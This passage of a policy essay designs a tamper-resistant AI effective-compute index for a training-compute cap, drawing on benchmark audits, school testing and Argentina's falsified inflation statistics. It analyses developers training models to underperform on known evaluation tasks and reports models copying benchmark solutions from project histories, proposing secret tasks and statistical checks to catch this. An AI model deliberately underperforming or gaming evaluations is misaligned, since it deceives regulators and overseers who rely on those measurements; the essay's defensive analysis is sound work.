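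British courts similarly use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue for the excluded party but generally can't discuss the evidence with them after seeing it. The same limit would weaken a developer's case, since its engineers understand the model's responses better than any reviewer does. The reviewers could reduce this problem by asking the engineers general questions that don't reveal the task. The regulator would also have to keep the list of reviewers short, because each additional person who knows the tasks could leak them. It would have to keep the tasks from other officials too, since a government that wants a particular reading may ask for them, as Argentina's did when it demanded the list of shops behind its price index.

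When the regulator retires a task, it can publish the question, the answer key, every developer's responses and the multiplier, which gives developers and independent researchers their fullest check on the reading. If they find a mistake, the regulator can correct the next reading, because the formula always calculates each reading from the base year. That correction can't make up for a year a developer has already spent under a cap that was too tight, so the regulator should retire some tasks every year instead of all at once.

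## Replacing tasks on a schedule

Keeping a task secret delays developers from learning it, but every use risks revealing it, so the regulator has to keep replacing tasks. The index compares every year with the base year, but nobody knows how much compute a new task would have taken in the base year.

### The yearly procedure

Once a year, the regulator would:

1. write new held-back tasks in the fields covered by the tasks it is about to retire;
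2. run the old and new tasks side by side on that year's models, while only the old ones count;
3. discard any new tasks that turn out to be faulty;
4. join the new tasks to the index and remove the old ones;
5. publish the retired tasks.

American states already do something similar with school tests. According to the Center for Assessment (2021), most questions on a state's test change from one year to the next, and states keep the scores comparable with statistical methods known as equating. In the 1990s Texas published its questions after each exam and wrote new ones for the following year, as Klein, Hamilton and colleagues explain in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). Each exam also contained trial questions that didn't count towards students' scores. The state kept these secret and used them to link one year's results to the next.

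How many tasks the regulator should retire each year depends on how long they stay secret. If it tests models on sealed machines, retiring a fifth may be enough, which means each task lasts five years. If it tests through the developers' own servers, where a single use exposes a task, the developers would still know four-fifths of the basket after a fifth was replaced. If they hid a 3x gain on all of those tasks, the cap would be 2.4 times too loose, so the regulator would need a new basket every year.

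### Joining the old and new tasks

The simplest way to join the two sets of tasks is to multiply their growth rates. Suppose the regulator replaces all ten tasks of the running example after the first year. In year one, developers suppress three of the old tasks, and the reading is 2.16 when the true gain is 3. The regulator also runs the new tasks that year, so it knows how much compute each one took. In year two, developers do their best on the new tasks and need only a third as much compute. The regulator multiplies 2.16 by 3 and gets about 6.5, but the true gain since the base year is 9.

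The table compares this method with one that also runs the new tasks on models from the base year.

| Year | True gain since base year | Index joined by growth rates | Cap set (FLOP) | Index using base-year models | Cap set (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.16 | 4.6×10^25 | 2.16 | 4.6×10^25 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.5 | 1.5×10^25 | 9 | 1.1×10^25 |
| 3 | 27 | 19.4 | 5.1×10^24 | 27 | 3.7×10^24 |

If the index uses only growth rates, the cap stays 1.39 times too loose permanently, even if no developer holds back again. Had the regulator kept the old tasks, the hidden gain would have reappeared as soon as developers stopped suppressing their results. Once those tasks are gone, no later measurement can be compared with the base year.

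British exam boards may have made the same mistake. Newton's report for the exam regulator Ofqual, *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, describes Alastair Pollitt's hypothesis about a new mathematics syllabus in 1986. Examiners probably accepted slightly weaker work for each grade that year because the content was unfamiliar. In 1987 they matched the 1986 standard, apparently forgetting the allowance. They matched each later year to the one before, so a concession meant for one group of students lowered the standard permanently.

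The regulator can avoid this problem by running the new tasks on stored base-year models. Suppose the best of these models, trained at the full cap of 10^26 FLOP, scores 53% on a new set of debugging problems. The regulator makes 53% the target score. If the least training compute used to reach 53% in year two was 1.1×10^25 FLOP, the multiplier is 10^26 / (1.1×10^25), or about 9. The same calculation for all ten tasks gives an index of about 9, regardless of what developers did in year one.

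The trial run would reveal the problem even earlier, because in year one the new tasks would show a gain of 3 since the base year while the old ones would show 2.16. If the new tasks have passed their checks by then, the regulator can use them immediately.

### What the regulator must keep

The regulator needs copies of the strongest base-year models from every developer, with reliable records of the compute used to train each one. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes two terabytes. Access through a developer's website is not enough, because companies regularly withdraw old models.

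Developers would benefit from passing off a newer model as a base-year one, so the regulator should collect its copies of the models during the base year. They have no reason to hand over weak base-year models, because a weak starting point makes later gains look larger and tightens their caps.

It must also keep the software, instructions and time limits it used with those models, because old models often do better with newer tools. If better tools raised the stored model's score so much that a year-two model needed 1.5 times as much compute to match it, the multiplier would fall from 9 to 6 and the cap would be 1.5 times too loose.

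Keeping the models is much easier than recreating them. A regulator without a copy could retrain the model if it had the original data and code, but a run of 10^26 FLOP in year two would exceed the correct cap ninefold, so the law would have to exempt it. The regulator could instead train a smaller model and extrapolate, but efficiency gains can differ with scale, as they did in the comparison of the transformer with the LSTM.

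### How AI tests have worn out

The procedure assumes that the regulator can keep writing sound tasks. In 2026, developers and test-makers found serious faults in three well-known benchmarks, two for programming and one for mathematics.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from bug reports in public software projects. A model has to fix the code without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three experts on each problem. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which made OpenAI wonder whether the models or the problems were the reason for the slow progress.

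OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that failures on the benchmark were often due to flaws in the problems. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description left out. The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

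OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. Each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's exact wording for some tasks. Such recall is especially helpful when a test is unfair, because a model that can reproduce the original fix can also supply the function name that the problem omits. In February OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

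That recommendation lasted until July. In eight months, the pass rate of the best models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while software engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Either figure plus the 80.3% pass rate exceeds 100%, so models must have passed broken tasks making up at least 8% of the set. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, and in other cases the models may have known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' change histories. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the post *SWE-Bench Pro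 is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

Expert authors and secrecy did not prevent errors in FrontierMath either. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people checked the results, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, as listed in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). It kept the old version available and ran a selection of notable models on the new one. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements.

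A regulator that corrects a task must likewise rerun its base-year models. Suppose a fifth of the answer keys in a mathematics set are wrong, so a base-year model that can solve half the problems scores 40%. If the regulator fixes the keys but keeps the old score, a newer model needs to solve only 40% of the problems to match it. That takes less compute than solving half, so the gain looks too large and the cap falls too far. Rerunning the stored model corrects the target to 50%.

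Broken tasks distort an index less than they distort a ranking of the latest models. If a test is unfair to base-year and current models alike, much of the error cancels out. The error from leaked answers remains, because only models trained after the leak can benefit from them.

### Leaks and suppression

A leaked answer makes a model look more capable than it is, so the index overstates the gain and the cap becomes too tight. Suppression has the opposite effect. Suppose the true gain is 3x and leaks double the measured gain on two of ten tasks. The index rises to 3.4x, which makes the cap 13% too tight. If developers also hide the gain on three other tasks, the index falls to 2.5x. That is closer to the true gain than the 2.16x that suppression alone would produce, but only because the two errors happen to partly cancel.

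The regulator should not expect the two errors to keep offsetting each other. Leaks have mostly raised results so far, but a cap would give developers a reason to remove leaked answers from their training data or to use the leaked questions to suppress their models' results. Replacing the task deals with either error, even if the regulator doesn't know which one occurred.

The new tasks should also be original. If the regulator takes them from old public material, as SWE-bench did, its base-year models may have memorised some of the answers. Base-year performance would then look too strong, later gains would look too small, and the cap would be too loose.

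### What school tests show over the long run

For decades, schools have given tests whose results affect the teachers who prepare students for them. Because teachers want scores to rise, the evidence from schools shows how familiarity distorts a test, but it applies to suppressing scores only by analogy.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district in the United States that switched from one commercial test to another in 1987. The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national average for the seventh month of third grade. In mathematics, the typical school's score fell from 4.25 to 3.7 when the new test arrived, then climbed to 4.3 by 1990. That year the researchers gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools, and the typical score was 3.83, about four months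 below the 1986 result. The district appeared to have recovered completely, but its students did worse than before on the old test, which their teachers no longer prepared them for.

To check whether the students had not tried hard because the test didn't matter, the researchers gave other students a second version of the district's current test under the same conditions. The results were within a month of the official ones. But part of the drop in 1987 came from the new test's more recent and harder national norms. Reading scores fell from 3.8 to 3.0 and barely recovered. The critique *Source of Lake Wobegon* points out that the study doesn't identify the district or the tests, which makes it difficult to repeat.

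Hoff (2000) reported that scores on a new state test typically start low, rise quickly for a couple of years, level off and then slowly fall, a cycle that the testing expert Koretz called "pretty much universal". *Study Disputes 'Plateau Effect' in Test Scores* (Sawchuk, 2009) described later research that found the levelling-off in some states but not across the country.

More convincing evidence comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students in every state. Teachers and schools gain little from its results, so they have little reason to prepare students for it. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores on the state's own test rose sharply between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP (Education Week, 2008). Koretz, Barron and colleagues found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*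 (1996) that Kentucky's teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

The gap in Texas was also large. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the racial or ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared the two kinds of test across the country from 2009 to 2024. It found that state results improved faster than NAEP results by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, while earlier studies had found 0.08. At the newer rate, the gap would reach a quarter of a standard deviation in ten years, about as much as third-graders in Tennessee gained in reading from small classes. Some of the difference may be genuine, since state tests and NAEP don't cover exactly the same material.

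Texas replaced its test questions every year, but their format and content stayed so similar that teachers could still prepare students for the kind of question they would see. Newton describes how teachers learn techniques that work only on familiar types of question and can move time away from topics that never come up. An AI developer could likewise learn to suppress performance on a type of task without seeing the particular questions. The regulator should therefore change the form of its tasks as well as their content.

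Schools can't freely change the design of their tests. The Center for Assessment warns that when a state does so, people should interpret any change in scores with caution. Many states have started a new series. Of the state results that Reardon and colleagues examined, only 17% were comparable between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests. Texas couldn't give its 1998 test to the fourth-graders of 1994, but a regulator that has stored old models can run new tasks on them. It can therefore change the design of its tasks and still compare new index values with old ones.

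A cap would probably reverse the pattern seen in schools. The index reading would fall further behind the true gain while developers knew the tasks, then jump when new tasks replaced them.

### Announced and unannounced dates

The regulator could announce when it will replace tasks or keep the date secret. Nobody has tried either approach in AI regulation, so the comparison relies on reasoning about incentives.

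If the regulator joins new tasks to old ones by growth rates alone, announcing the replacement date tells developers when suppression is most profitable. In the earlier invented example, one year under a cap 1.39 times too loose was worth $270 million to a developer. If hiding its gain on three tasks would cost the developer $400 million in sales, it normally has no reason to hide it. But in the last year before a replacement, the same suppression loosens the cap permanently, which is worth about $1,760 million over ten years at the same discount rate, so the developer hides the gain that year.

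Manipulation can still be profitable when the replacement date is secret. If each year has a one-in-five chance of being the last before a replacement, the expected benefit is about $570 million, which is more than the cost. Running new tasks on base-year models brings the benefit back down to $270 million whether or not developers know the date, so the method of joining the tasks matters more than secrecy.

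Developers could also delay releases until after a reading. Suppose the regulator takes its reading each December from the models on sale. A developer that finishes a more efficient model in September could wait until January to release it. If every developer did this, each reading would miss four months of progress, and at 3x a year the cap would be too loose by a factor of 1.44. The error wouldn't compound, because the next reading would include the delayed models, but it would last as long as developers kept delaying. Holding back a flagship product for four months would lose a lot of sales, so shorter delays are more likely. A one-month delay would make the cap about 10% too loose.

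An unannounced reading date would make it harder to influence the index by delaying releases, since a developer would have to hold back its best models all year. But a regulator that can choose any date could choose the one that gives the result it wants, and companies need to know when their caps will change. A better solution is to require developers to register every model as soon as its training ends and to base the reading on registered models, including those not yet on sale, so that developers gain nothing by delaying a release.

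With that rule in place, the regulator can publish its replacement schedule. It could retire a fifth of the basket every December, so that no single replacement date would be worth waiting for. It should still choose the tasks at random, and only after developers have handed over their models, so that no developer can limit its suppression to tasks that are about to be retired.

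## Protecting the office that computes the index: Argentina, 2007 to 2015

Random draws and sealed task files protect an index from the developers it restricts, but not from a government that controls the office computing it. Argentina's government took over its consumer price index in 2007, and for almost nine years the national statistics institute, INDEC, published inflation figures that were less than half of most independent estimates.

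### Who gained from a low figure

*Learning from Potentially-Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) traces the episode to 2005, when annual inflation reached 12.3%. President Néstor Kirchner's government didn't want to give up the expansionary policies that fed inflation. In 2006 it tried price controls and boycotts of retailers, and when inflation stayed above 10%, it turned to manipulating the index.

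A low official inflation figure saved the government money because some of its bonds paid more when that figure rose. Bonds linked to inflation or growth made up almost half of Argentina's foreign debt, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008). An economist quoted in MercoPress' *The Economist and latest “hocus-pocus” from the Kirchners* (2008) put the saving at about $500 million for 2007. In GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* (2011), the former finance secretary Miguel Kiguel estimated that the manipulation had cut the debt by $22 billion and interest payments by $800 million.

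The figure also mattered in wage talks, because unions want raises that keep up with prices. It mattered too in the 2007 presidential election, which Kirchner's wife, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, won. Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician who ran the index until January 2007, believed the election was the main motive for the interference. She also recalled an official who justified it as a way to pay bondholders less than they were owed.

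Much of the government's gain didn't last. Investors demanded higher interest rates, and unions ignored the official figure and negotiated raises of 20% to 30% a year. The state pension system came to hold most of the debt, so the government was mostly underpaying Argentines. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, considered the savings negligible compared with the damage. He thought the government had more likely wanted to hide a rise in inflation that it expected to be temporary, and then found the lie harder to admit each year. The regulator of a compute cap could face the same difficulty. In the running example, an office that admitted the truth after three years would have to cut the cap from 1.0×10^25 FLOP to 3.7×10^24 at once and explain why.

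Understating inflation also made Argentina's economy appear to grow faster, because real growth is growth in money terms minus the rise in prices. Argentina had issued warrants that paid their holders only if growth passed a certain rate. Cavallo and his co-authors write that the government falsified its growth figures too, partly for political reasons and partly to avoid paying on a warrant.

### The demand for the list of shops

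INDEC collected prices from a sample of shops, and Argentine law kept the names of those shops secret. Anyone who knew the sample could lower the index without lowering prices in general by pressuring those shops to hold down the prices of the sampled brands.

Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, pressed INDEC's officials from Easter 2006 to January 2007 to hand over data under statistical secrecy and to change how they calculated the index, according to a court judgment reported by La Voz. INDEC did not report to him. The appeal judges stressed that he particularly needed to know who supplied the prices and which brands INDEC recorded, according to Cholila Online (2025). INDEC's staff had to take special measures to protect the data from his calls and demands.

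His request for the shops' names is well documented, but his purpose is less certain. The complaint behind the trial, as La Voz described it, alleged that he wanted to "visit" the shops and that he replaced Bevacqua because she refused to name them.

In 2006 his office also asked INDEC to reduce the weight of items with high inflation through automatic substitutions, and to record prices from the government's price-control lists even where shops didn't stock the goods. Bevacqua says that Moreno asked her to drop decimals instead of rounding them, which would turn a monthly rate of 1.9% into 1%. The Economist's *The price of cooking the books* (2012) calculated that 1.9% a month compounds to 25.3% a year, compared with 12.7% for 1% a month.

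### January 2007

INDEC updated its estimate of the month's inflation every week. *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007*, by the prosecutors in Moreno's trial (Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz, 2024), lists the estimates for January 2007. The first was 1.5%, and the second and third were 2.1%. Then Beatriz Paglieri, an aide of Moreno's, arrived at INDEC, and the third week's estimate became 1.5%. The fourth, made after the government had pushed out Bevacqua and another senior statistician, was 1.1%. Compounded over a year, 2.1% a month is 28% and 1.1% a month is 14%.

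These figures come from the prosecution's outline of its case. A weekly estimate can fall for legitimate reasons as new prices come in, but two different estimates for the same week are harder to explain that way. The prosecutors also cite testimony that Paglieri's team put patches and limits into INDEC's software. A presidential decree gave Paglieri Bevacqua's job. The official figure for February was 0.3%.

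In 2024 a federal court convicted Moreno of abuse of authority and destroying public records, gave him a suspended three-year sentence and barred him from public office for six years. The appeal court upheld the conviction in May 2025 by two votes to one, along with Paglieri's, and the Supreme Court could still review it. The appeal judges refused to add a charge of falsifying official documents, so the conviction covers the pressure on INDEC up to January 2007 but not the nine years of figures that followed. MercoPress' *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence* (2024) quotes Moreno as claiming that the judiciary had found INDEC's statistics correct.

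### Official and unofficial figures

INDEC put inflation for 2007 at 8.5%. In January 2008, former staff announced their own estimate of 22% to 26%. Their data showed that prices in greater Buenos Aires had risen 19.1% in the first nine months of the year, and they used projections for the last quarter. Their range implies that prices rose between 2.4% and 5.8% in that quarter, and even the high end is slightly slower than the pace up to September. Unions and private firms estimated 15% to 20% for the year, so the former staff's estimate may have been somewhat high, but even the lowest of these estimates was well above INDEC's.

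In June 2008 INDEC adopted a new method that made low figures easier to produce. If a product's price rose too sharply, INDEC removed it from the index on the ground that shoppers would buy something else. Suppose nine products out of ten rise by 1% in a month and one rises by 10%. The average is 1.9%, but without the tenth product it is 1%. Excluding such a product every month halves measured annual inflation. The official figure for May 2008 was 0.6%, while almost all independent estimates were above 1%.

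Ana María Edwin, who later headed INDEC, defended the rule by saying that poor people stop buying tomatoes when the price goes up a lot. A good price index does adjust for changes in what people buy. It gives the expensive product less weight and counts the price of whatever people buy instead, whereas INDEC's rule only removed price rises.

Other economists kept publishing higher estimates, and in February 2011 Moreno used a law against misleading advertising to give more than half a dozen consultancies 48 hours to explain their methods. INDEC, whose figures the firms were contradicting, reviewed their answers. The government then fined several of them, and Bevacqua, 500,000 pesos each. One firm, Economía y Regiones, stopped publishing its estimate in March, citing "unjust persecution". Appeal courts eventually revoked all the fines on the consultancies, according to El Cronista. The government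 had also brought civil and criminal charges against Bevacqua for producing her own index. The criminal case was still open in April 2016, nine years after she lost her job, according to Significance (2016).

The government also put pressure on public bodies. In 2009 it asked five public universities to study INDEC, and only the University of Buenos Aires published its findings. GlobalCapital reported that the other four feared for their state funding. The Buenos Aires report found that wages had risen 80% between March 2007 and April 2010 while the official index rose 28%, and it called the problem "fundamentally of an institutional nature". Provinces with their own price indices depended on federal money, and by 2012 seven had announced that they would stop publishing those indices.

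### Cavallo's test

Cavallo, then at MIT, used a source of prices that the government couldn't tamper with. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software read supermarket websites in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela every day and recorded the price of each product on sale, an average of about 20,000 products per shop. For each category, such as milk or eggs, he took the geometric mean of the daily price changes. He combined the categories using the weights in each country's official index, except in Venezuela, where the data had no categories. He compared the result with official inflation for food, drink and household products.

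The four other countries provide a check on the method. In Chile, inflation averaged 3.00% a year in the online data and 3.19% in the official data. In Venezuela, the averages were 27.43% and 29.38%. In Colombia, both measures fell from about 8% to about 3% between late 2008 and late 2009. In Brazil, the two series matched in level but less well in timing. Cavallo attributes this to the supermarket, which had only 15% of the market in a city with a small weight in the national index.

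In Argentina, average annual inflation was 20.14% in online prices and 8.38% in the official data. Over the whole period, online prices more than doubled, while the official index rose by 35%. Cavallo found no innocent explanation for the gap. Prices from a second, much smaller supermarket with richer customers gave similar results. So did the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point, because shops raised those prices quickly once the controls ended. He also recalculated the cost of the basic food basket that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty, and found that it rose by 91%, compared with 31% in INDEC's figures. With his prices, 6.69% of the population was in extreme poverty in early 2011, compared with 2.5% in the official figures.

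The test covers only goods that supermarkets sell, which make up just under half of Argentina's index by weight, and it relies on one or two shops. But the same limits applied in the other countries, where the method worked.

The official figures also followed the online ones from month to month more closely than in any of the other four countries. An index built from one third of the daily online inflation looks almost the same as INDEC's. Cavallo infers that officials probably altered the totals at the end of the calculation, a step only a handful of people see, and left the thousands of individual prices alone. Anyone who checked only whether official inflation rose and fell with other measures would therefore have found nothing wrong.

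### How long the correction took

*The Economist* dropped INDEC's figures in February 2012, two years after adding a warning footnote. By then official inflation was 9.7%, while PriceStats, a company that tracks online prices, put it at 24.4%. Since the start of 2007 prices had risen 44% by INDEC's count and 137% by PriceStats's. The magazine explained in *Don't lie to me, Argentina* (2012) that it chose PriceStats because the company was in the United States, "beyond the Argentine government's reach", and because it feared that a provincial office would come under pressure. PriceStats worked with Cavallo's project at MIT, so its figures are not a fully independent confirmation of his.

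The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which expects its members to supply reliable data, acted more slowly. In 2010 it agreed with the government on a plan to repair the statistics. In February 2012 it found no improvement, and in February 2013 it censured Argentina. INDEC introduced a new index in January 2014. Its monthly figures were similar to the unofficial ones at first but began to diverge again within a few months.

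El Cronista reported that an Argentine federal appeal court backed INDEC's measurements for a second time in a case brought by a holder of inflation-linked bonds. Moreno took the ruling as vindication. The ruling is the best evidence on his side, but it doesn't explain why supermarket prices doubled while the official index rose by a third.

The manipulation ended when a president from the opposition took office in December 2015. The new head of INDEC, Jorge Todesca, whose consultancy Moreno had fined, compared the institute to scorched earth and suspended the index. In January 2016 the government declared a national statistical emergency. Bevacqua, who had returned as technical director, said a new index would take eight months, but she lost that post too in February, according to LatinNews. In May the country still had no official measure of inflation. For the long-run series in *Serie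 completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*, Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016) had to join the official index up to 2007 to online prices for later years.

Few Argentines had believed the false figures. In a survey experiment in December 2012, Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia gave people an inflation figure of 10%, 20% or 30%, described as either official or unofficial. People still used the official figures but corrected for the bias, treating an official 10% roughly like an unofficial 20%. Payments on an inflation-linked bond don't include that correction, because the bond's terms refer to the official index. A compute cap would also follow a false index reading, even if everyone knew it was false.

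### The overdue basket of 2026

Argentina's index became controversial again in 2026, this time over an outdated basket. INDEC's weights date from 2004, when households spent less on services and more on goods. It had prepared new weights from a 2017–2018 survey and planned to use them from 10 February. On 2 February its director, Marco Lavagna, resigned, and the economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the change until disinflation was "consolidated", according to MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026). The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called this interference and pointed out that the new method had been ready for over a year.

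Estimates of the new basket's effect differ. An official quoted in Infobae's *La explicación del Gobierno por la postergación de la medición del IPC* (2026) claimed that it would have lowered the figure by a tenth of a point. Market sources cited by Otaola, of Reuters, expected about 3.2% for January on the new basket, compared with 2.5% on the old one. According to Río Negro's *Inflación y la salida de Marco Lavagna*, inflation for 2025 would have been 33.6% instead of 31.5%. In El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*, the consultancy Qualy calculated that prices had risen 344.3% since December 2023, 15.5 points more than on the official index. That difference makes the price level 3.6% higher.

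None of this is evidence that INDEC is falsifying prices again. A government can also reasonably worry that a new basket will confuse comparisons with earlier months, although INDEC could solve that by publishing both indices for a year. But the government first suggested it would switch in the second half of 2026, and has since backed away. Ámbito's *INDEC* reported that on 29 September the government's spokesman accepted that the index needed updating but ruled out the change because an election year was approaching.

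Delay may be the easiest way to interfere with a compute cap. Old tasks leak, and models eventually solve nearly all of them, so a government that wanted a looser cap could keep putting off replacing them, without falsifying anything.

### What carries over to a compute cap

Argentina's methods would loosen a compute cap even if every developer were honest. The table applies them to the uneven basket used earlier, in which efficiency doubled on six tasks, quadrupled on three and rose tenfold on one. The cap starts at 10^26 FLOP.

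| What the office does | Reading | Cap (FLOP) | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the index honestly | 2.89 | 3.5×10^25 | 1.00 |
| Removes the task with the sharpest gain | 2.52 | 4.0×10^25 | 1.15 |
| Drops the decimals | 2 | 5.0×10^25 | 1.45 |
| Reports a third of the increase | 1.63 | 6.1×10^25 | 1.77 |

Dropping decimals matters less as the index grows, because the formula always starts from the base year and rounding 24.2 down to 24 hardly changes the cap. Reporting only a third of each year's increase would make the cap 5.6 times too loose after three years, about twice the error from developers who suppress three tasks in ten. Removing the sharpest gain does the least damage but is probably the most likely manipulation, since an office can present it as routine removal of an outlier.

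Argentina's government ran the statistics office and had its own reasons to want a low reading, because it owed the debt and faced the voters. But under a compute cap, developers are the first to want a low reading, and a government may be enforcing the cap against their wishes. Whether the government comes to want one too depends partly on how states divide up the work. If each state calculates its own index and sets its own cap, a low reading gives its companies an advantage over foreign rivals. Much of that advantage disappears if a joint office sets one cap for everyone, because the rivals get the same looser cap.

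Some states may want the index to read too high. A country whose developers have too few chips to reach the cap loses nothing when a high reading lowers it, while its competitors are held back. A joint office should therefore expect pressure to raise the index as well as to lower it.

A government that sides with its developers also has an option that Moreno lacked. He would have had to persuade shops to hold down prices they wanted to raise. A government with the task list could pass it to developers who already want to do badly on those tasks. The developers would suppress their results and the office would measure those results accurately, so its records would contain no false numbers.

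Manipulation of an effective-compute index would also be harder for outsiders to notice. Any Argentine could compare the official inflation figure with their supermarket receipts, and former INDEC staff knew how to calculate the index themselves. Few people outside the developers and the regulator know how much compute a model took to train, so a false reading could last longer than INDEC's did.

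### Protections for the office

The head of the office and its senior statisticians need fixed terms that a minister can't cut short. They should be dismissed only for proven misconduct, and only by a body that has no say over the cap. In January 2007 the government replaced the people in charge of the price index in less than a month, and the figure changed too. The office's budget needs similar protection, since the universities kept quiet for fear of losing theirs. Tenure can't prevent all interference. In 2026 the government stopped the new basket without dismissing Lavagna.

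The law should also forbid officials outside the office to ask for the tasks, since a minister needs only the index value to set the cap. But Argentina's shop list was already secret by law, and the staff defended it for most of 2006, until Moreno's aide took over the department. To make the protection depend less on who is in charge, the office could encrypt the task file with a key divided among five people appointed by different bodies, so that opening it requires any three of them to agree. It should log every request for access and send the log to the outside reviewers who handle disputes.

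Sealing the tasks makes it harder for staff to expose manipulation publicly. INDEC's former staff could say what they knew in the street, but an employee of a secret testing office might commit a crime by doing the same. The law should let staff take complaints to the outside reviewers, who already have clearance to see the tasks.

A published method would have made several of INDEC's changes harder. In 2007 the institute announced "methodological changes" but never disclosed the details, and it stopped publishing some of the detailed series. The regulator should therefore publish its method, including its rules for removing a task, and apply any change only from the following year. The law should set the dates of readings and task replacements so that a minister can't postpone them with an announcement. A second team, outside the control of the officials who compute the index, should recalculate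 the reading from the results on each task. If Cavallo is right that officials changed INDEC's totals at the last step, this check would have exposed the changes.

Foreign or joint staff would make that second team more credible. *The Economist* trusted PriceStats largely because Argentina couldn't fine the company or fire its staff. Under an international agreement, several states could appoint the statisticians and pay them from a common budget. Developers and their governments will fear that a foreign official could steal a model's weights or leak the tasks, so joint staff might see only scores and compute records. They could still recalculate the reading, but they couldn't tell whether the tasks were fair. Outside supervision without staff in the office is weaker, and in Argentina the manipulation continued for almost three years after the IMF's censure.

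Finally, the law should protect anyone who publishes a rival index. Courts overturned Argentina's fines, but only after one firm had stopped publishing, and the case against Bevacqua continued after the government that brought it had left office. Under a compute cap, a right to publish would be of little use without data on training compute. The regulator would have to give approved outsiders that data, to use with the retired tasks, and let them publish a reading that contradicts its own.

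## Checking a reading against other evidence

Cavallo could show that Argentina's official inflation figures were wrong because supermarkets published prices that the government did not control. Checking an effective-compute index also requires a second source. The regulator can create one by testing developers on some tasks they know and some they don't.

### Comparing published and held-back tasks

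A regulator could write 100 tasks, publish a random 50, keep the other 50 secret, and test every model on both sets. A developer that trains its model to fail known questions will show smaller gains on the published tasks than on the secret ones. An honest developer will show similar gains on both, because the tasks were split at random.

The gains won't be identical, because some tasks improve faster than others. Assume, as in the earlier example of a secret draw, that the natural logarithms of the gains have a standard deviation of 0.6. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

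0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.12

If the true gain is 3x and a developer hides all of it on 30% of the published tasks, the average log gain across the published tasks falls by 0.3 × ln 3, or 0.33, which is about 2.7 standard errors. An honest developer would show a gap that large by chance about three times in a thousand.

Suppose the regulator investigates whenever the gap exceeds 0.20, which would happen to an honest developer one year in twenty. The table gives the chance of catching a developer that suppresses more or less than in the example. The overrun factor is the factor by which the developer would exceed the cap if the index used only the published tasks.

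| Share of published tasks suppressed | Gap | Overrun factor | Chance of detection, unrelated tasks | Chance of detection, paired tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.12 | 25% | 56% |
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.25 | 57% | 91% |
| 30% | 0.33 | 1.39 | 84% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.73 | over 99% | over 99% |

The last column is for a regulator that writes its tasks in pairs, such as two debugging problems of the same kind and difficulty, and publishes one of each. If the gains within a pair have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error falls to 0.06, and the regulator can investigate any gap above 0.10. Writing pairs is worthwhile because a developer that hides only a little is the hardest to catch and gives up the least.

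Waiting for more years of data may not help. If a developer suppresses the same 10% of tasks for three years, the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.33. But if each task keeps the same pace every year, the standard error also triples, and the gap stays at 0.9 standard errors. The gap reaches 1.6 standard errors only if each task's pace varies independently from year to year.

With 50 secret tasks, the regulator could leave the published tasks out of the reading altogether. The published tasks are still worth scoring, because a gap between the two sets suggests that a developer is willing to hold back, and may be doing so in ways that secret tasks can't detect. The regulator can also compare last year's secret tasks with new ones, since a gap there would suggest that last year's tasks have leaked.

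### What weakens the comparison

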